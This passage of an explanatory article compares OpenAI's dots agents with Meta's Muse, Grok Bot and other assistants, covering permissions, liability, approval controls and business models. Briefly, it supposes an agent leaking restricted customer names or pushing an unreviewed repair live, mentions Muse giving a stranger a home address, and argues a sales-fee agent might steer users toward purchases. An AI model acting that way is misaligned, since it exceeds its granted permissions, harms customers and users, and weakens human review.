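OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots, which an employer sets up for a single defined job. Riley reports that OpenAI tested them internally on procurement and invoice processing. Customers begin with small pilots, in which OpenAI's engineers help decide what each dot is responsible for. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let companies manage specialist dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing and securing AI agents.

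| | Personal dot | @ChatGPT | Specialist dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The employee | An administrator | The employer, with help from OpenAI in the pilot |
| Whose access it uses | The employee's | That of the accounts the administrator connects | Its own, with separate credentials |
| What it does | Whatever its user assigns | Answers questions and drafts work for a team | One defined job |
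| Status in early December 2026 | Available | Available on Enterprise | Preview and pilots |

Separate credentials should make a specialist dot easier to control. An invoice dot could have access to the purchasing system but not to the finance director's email. It could keep working after an employee leaves, and the employer could log its actions separately from that person's. But a specialist dot has no individual user to notice when something looks odd, so the employer has to assign someone to watch for problems.

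### A bug reported in Slack

Riley doesn't specify whether the dots that investigate bugs reported in OpenAI's own Slack are personal or specialist. In this invented example, a software engineer named Priya has asked her personal dot to watch a channel where the support team reports problems. One night, a colleague named Sam writes that customers can't download their receipts.

| What the dot does | Whose permission matters |
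|---|---|
| Reads Sam's message | Priya's Slack account must have access to the channel, and the employer must allow the Slack plugin |
| Searches the code for the cause | Priya's account must be able to open the code |
| Has Codex write and test a repair | Priya's role must include Codex, and the employer pays for the work |
| Posts its findings in the channel | Priya may have to approve the message, depending on the settings |
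| Puts the repair into the live product | Priya's account and the employer's rules must allow it, and a second engineer may have to approve |

Sam's message starts the work, but it shouldn't give the dot any new permissions. If Sam then asks for the names of the affected customers, the dot should ask Priya first, because she may be allowed to see those names when Sam is not, and everyone in the channel could read the answer. OpenAI's testers found weaknesses before the launch, so a company can add protection by keeping customer records out of the apps that Priya's dot can use.

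Suppose the repair fixes the receipts but charges some customers twice. The dot can't be held accountable in any useful sense, so the question is which people or companies should be.

Priya's employer is almost certainly responsible to the customers, because they bought the product from that company and had no dealings with the dot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled similarly in a simpler case, holding Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. That decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it wasn't about an agent that changes software.

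Within the company, who is at fault depends on what people knew and approved. If Priya had the test results but approved the repair without reading them, some of the fault is Priya's. Blaming Priya would be much less fair if an administrator had let dots change the live product without review and the work finished while Priya was asleep.

Whether the employer could recover money from OpenAI would depend on their contract and local law. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms that settle who pays for a dot's mistake, but it tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

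A specialist dot would have no Priya. Before the pilot begins, the company could reduce the confusion by naming the person who will review the dot's repairs and giving that person the authority to turn the dot off.

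## How do dots compare with Meta's Muse and other assistants?

Muse, Meta's personal agent, is the closest rival to dots. It does many of the same jobs and is free for most uses, but in late October Meta reported users only in the US and Canada. Dots cost at least $20 a month and are available in Europe too. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, lets each user run several agents at once.

### Is the December release a move against Muse?

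Fortune's December 2 headline presented the wider release as OpenAI stepping up a fight with Muse, but the article makes a weaker case for this. Forlini describes dots as a rival to Muse in one sentence, then gives OpenAI's explanation, which concerns efficiency and what the company learned from Pro users. None of the briefing remarks Forlini quotes mentions Meta.

The timing does fit the headline. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and OpenAI announced dots three weeks later. Huamani reported that Muse had grown rapidly in popularity after Meta's conference the week before DevDay. In December, OpenAI lowered the entry price for dots to $20 a month, the same price as the cheaper of Muse's two paid plans.

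But three weeks is too short to build something like dots, so the launch of Muse can't be why OpenAI made them. The earlier agent OpenClaw influenced both products. According to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), which retells a report by The Verge, OpenClaw inspired Muse, although Meta built Muse from scratch. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

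Journalists have compared dots with Muse since launch day. The headline on Capelouto's launch report called dots OpenAI's "Muse competitor", and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, called them an answer to Muse. This coverage shows that the products overlap but is weak evidence of what OpenAI's executives were thinking.

There is also an ordinary explanation for the order of events. OpenAI often releases new features on its more expensive plans first, Forlini notes, as it did with Codex in May 2025. SpaceX's AI business did the same with Grok Bot, which it opened to its top plans on August 11. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced access on cheaper plans ten days later. Muse hadn't launched yet, so a company can clearly expand access in this order without responding to Muse.

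The two companies also began with different customers. Fried described OpenAI as targeting high-end subscribers, mostly developers, while Meta offered Muse to the enormous audience it already had. Each has since moved toward the other's customers. A few hours before OpenAI introduced dots, Meta announced that Muse could connect to tools that small businesses use. *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business* (Hale, 2026) calls this product Muse for Small Business. In December, OpenAI put household chores at the top of its announcement.

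Fortune's headline is therefore a fair description of the market but a less convincing explanation of the release. OpenAI would probably have brought dots to Plus anyway once they were cheap enough to run, and Muse gave it a reason to do so sooner.

### What Muse does

People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and they can give it a name and an avatar. It runs on Muse Spark, which Meta described at the launch as its most capable model. Like a dot, it has a virtual machine with a browser in its maker's cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, and makes suggestions without being asked.

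Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives examples based on what people already do in Meta's apps. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a dinner party menu and remember the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta also advertises that Muse can negotiate, for instance to sell a car for more or lower a bill. Meta promises more here than OpenAI does in its internet bill example, which ends with a search for better deals.

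A second agent, called Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. The user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. In OpenAI's tests, dots made more mistakes when the limits changed from one job to the next, and a permission that expires would help in that situation.

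Meta executives told Axios they were wary of approval fatigue. Muse therefore asks before more sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and goes ahead with low-risk actions the user has already authorized. OpenAI's approach is similar.

Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. Link's free protection on eligible purchases includes free returns and coverage for lost items, damaged items and price drops. Someone who buys a television through Muse and then sees it for $300 less might be able to claim the difference from Link. OpenAI has announced no similar coverage for ChatGPT Wallet, so a dot's user would have to rely on the store's price-match policy or their own card's protection.

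Muse also has an advantage for people with several computers. In October, dots could connect to only one Mac at a time. Voorhees points out that a Muse can join Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices in a private network, and would like dots to do the same.

### How many people use Muse

Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of those people used it daily, which would be at least 2.5 million. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected.

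These are Meta's own figures. Setting up a free agent takes little commitment, and three-quarters of the people who did so were not using it every day. Zuckerberg also told analysts that Muse was at "more than twice the level that Threads started at". He can't have meant sign-ups, because Threads, Meta's rival to X, had 100 million within a week of its 2023 launch. He may have meant the share of people who came back each day.

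Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October. OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count for dots, which were then available only on its more expensive plans.

Reviewers disagree about which agent works better. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) used both and decided to stay with Muse for now, while Newton was more impressed with dots than with the other agents.

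### Problems with Muse since its launch

Muse had other early problems besides giving a home address to a stranger. In an internal experiment, Meta had human contractors handle phone calls, and one made a racist remark during a call. Meta rolled the experiment back after employees raised privacy concerns, TechSpot reports. People who let an AI agent handle a call would not expect a contractor to hear the details.

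Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly. By September 30 it was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so a dot may be unable to place an Amazon order even with its user's approval. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Users can reduce the risk of losing an account by checking a service's rules before asking a dot or a Muse to book a table.

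Meta hopes to avoid such conflicts by having agents deal with a store's own agent instead of clicking through its website. It is developing a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses worry about losing their direct relationship with customers.

Muse's privacy defaults are similar to those for dots on personal plans. Meta may use what people write to Muse unless they opt out. It promises not to share conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems.

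Meta has also promised a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, by the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read anything on it. If this works as described, it would protect users better than OpenAI does now, since OpenAI lets some authorized people look at a user's content.

Dots have no comparable list of public incidents, but they have had far less exposure, since Muse was free from the start and attracted millions of people in its first weeks. Muse's record is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong with personal agents than for judging which of the two is safer.

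### Who pays for the agent

OpenAI charges the people who use dots. Meta wants businesses to pay for Muse, which has no advertising. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Individuals would pay only for more use or more advanced models, through plans that cost $20 and $100 a month at launch.

A subscription keeps out everyone who won't or can't pay. It also gives OpenAI a reason to limit how much a dot does, perhaps by having it check apartment listings less often, because each extra task costs the company money and brings in no more revenue. But OpenAI has little reason to push purchases, because a subscriber pays $20 whether the dot recommends buying a new television or keeping the old one.

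A fee on sales lets Meta offer Muse to far more people, but Meta earns it only when they buy something. When someone asks for help with a slow laptop, Meta would earn a fee if they bought a $900 replacement but nothing if they deleted some large files. An agent built to increase sales might mention the new laptop first. It might also favor stores that pay Meta, and the user would have trouble noticing because the agent did the browsing. Osmonbekov makes the related point that Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

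This argument is based on incentives. There appears to be no public evidence that Muse steers people toward purchases, and in October the fee was still a plan. Muse also asks before each purchase, and Meta has a reason to be careful because people who regret what Muse bought may stop using it. The argument could be tested by giving Muse and a dot the same requests, including some for which the best advice is to buy nothing, and comparing the answers.

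Zuckerberg said Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American who uses its apps, and expects Muse to bring in even more per person. Unless its fee on purchases is high, Meta needs Muse to handle a large part of people's shopping. At a hypothetical fee of 5%, earning $300 a year from one person would take $6,000 of purchases, or 30 purchases at $200 each. At 2%, it would take 75.

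The two business models have some similarities. Muse is also expensive to run, so Meta too has a reason to limit free tasks that never lead to a sale, such as watching an inbox for messages from a child's school. The models would become more similar if OpenAI began charging stores for purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet.

### Grok Bot

Grok Bot is older than both Muse and dots. It began as a beta on August 11, and its makers announced version 1.0 on November 2. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it mainly as a tool for work, with examples such as updating sales records, processing invoices and reproducing a software bug.

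Its main difference from dots is that one person can run many Bots. Each can have a specialty, such as expenses or recruiting, and one can act as a "chief of staff" that manages the others. Bots can message each other, and the user can put them in a group chat where they divide up the work. A user can also have a Bot follow along during a job, save the steps as a routine, and repeat them.

Grok Bot's separate Bots would solve one of the problems Voorhees had with dots, which mix messages about several projects in a single conversation. OpenAI told Voorhees that it knew how popular Grok Bot's approach was. But a user's Bots share one cloud computer, so they don't necessarily keep information separate. The Bot that handles personal email might be able to open a file that another Bot downloaded for a work project.

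Grok Bot uses the accounts and cloud of Cursor, a coding service. Each user's machine is isolated from everyone else's, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. Sensitive actions can require approval, and SpaceXAI recommends that users add "Ask first" rules, which resemble the Custom Rules for dots, for actions such as sending, deleting and purchasing. When a website needs a password or a two-factor code, the user takes over the Bot's computer and enters it.

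SpaceXAI's launch announcement is less cautious than its documentation. It quotes an employee who feels two to three times more efficient because the Bot works "without me verifying and reviewing". That is a poor example to follow with an agent that can send messages and change business records.

Grok Bot comes with some paid subscriptions. Cursor's *Plans and billing* lists it as part of the Premium, Super and Ultra levels of The X Subscription, but not Plus or Free. Several older Cursor, Grok and X plans also include it. Using it counts against a weekly allowance. A free trial provides a fixed amount of work within seven days, and one long job can use all of it.

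On the older plans, a Bot that is already working can finish its job after passing the monthly spending limit, so people who allow extra paid use may get a higher bill than they expected.

As of December 4, Grok can make phone calls too, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*. The user approves each call before it starts, follows a live transcript, and can join in or hang up. Grok has to identify itself as a virtual assistant. It calls from the user's own verified number and can only call US numbers. The feature requires an X Premium subscription or higher, with no extra charge. EconoTimes describes calling as a feature of Grok, the general assistant, so it is unclear whether a Bot can make calls as part of a longer job.

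Phone calls could matter for some of the errands OpenAI advertises. For example, an internet provider may offer its best discount only to customers who call and threaten to leave, but a dot's own calls and texts are only with its user. Grok's users remain responsible for following the rules on recording calls and telemarketing.

### Instinct and the largest technology companies

Forlini and Fried both name the startup Instinct as another competitor, but neither describes its product.

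The largest technology companies have been adding similar abilities to assistants that many people already have:

- **Google** introduced Gemini Agent in November 2025 for US subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. It could organize an inbox and make bookings, with the user's confirmation for important steps.
- **Anthropic** introduced Cowork in January 2026. It let Claude carry out multi-step tasks with files on the user's own computer.
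- **Microsoft** announced in April 2025 that Copilot would be able to book tickets and restaurant tables on partner websites.
- **Amazon** announced Alexa+ in February 2025, at no extra cost for members of its Prime program. It can order products and book services by voice.
- **Apple** had a newly revamped Siri by late September 2026, but Fried judged that Apple's AI was not really at the agent stage.

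Most of these descriptions date from when the products were introduced, and the companies have probably added many features since. Someone who already pays for one of these services should check what that service can do now before subscribing to ChatGPT Plus for a dot.

### Dots, Muse and Grok Bot side by side

The date in each cell shows when the information was current.

| | Dots | Muse | Grok Bot |
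|---|---|---|---|
| Price | From $20 a month, with ChatGPT Plus (December 2) | Free for most uses; $20 or $100 a month for more (September 8) | Comes with certain paid X, Grok and Cursor plans (November 3) |
| Where the agent runs | OpenAI's cloud; can also use the owner's computer with permission (December 2) | Meta's cloud (September 8) | A cloud computer (August 11) |
| Number of agents | One personal dot (December 2) | Apparently one (September 8) | Several, on a shared computer (August 11) |
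| Purchases | ChatGPT Wallet, only in the US (December 2) | Stripe's Link, with a one-time card (September 8) | Possible, with an "Ask first" rule recommended (undated documentation) |
| Approval | Required for every Wallet purchase and some other actions (December 2) | Required for sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying (September 8) | Depends on the tool, the risk and the user's rules (undated documentation) |
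| Availability | Supported regions, including the EEA, the UK and Switzerland (December 2) | Users in the US and Canada (October 21) | Eligible subscribers on Mac and iPhone (November 3) |
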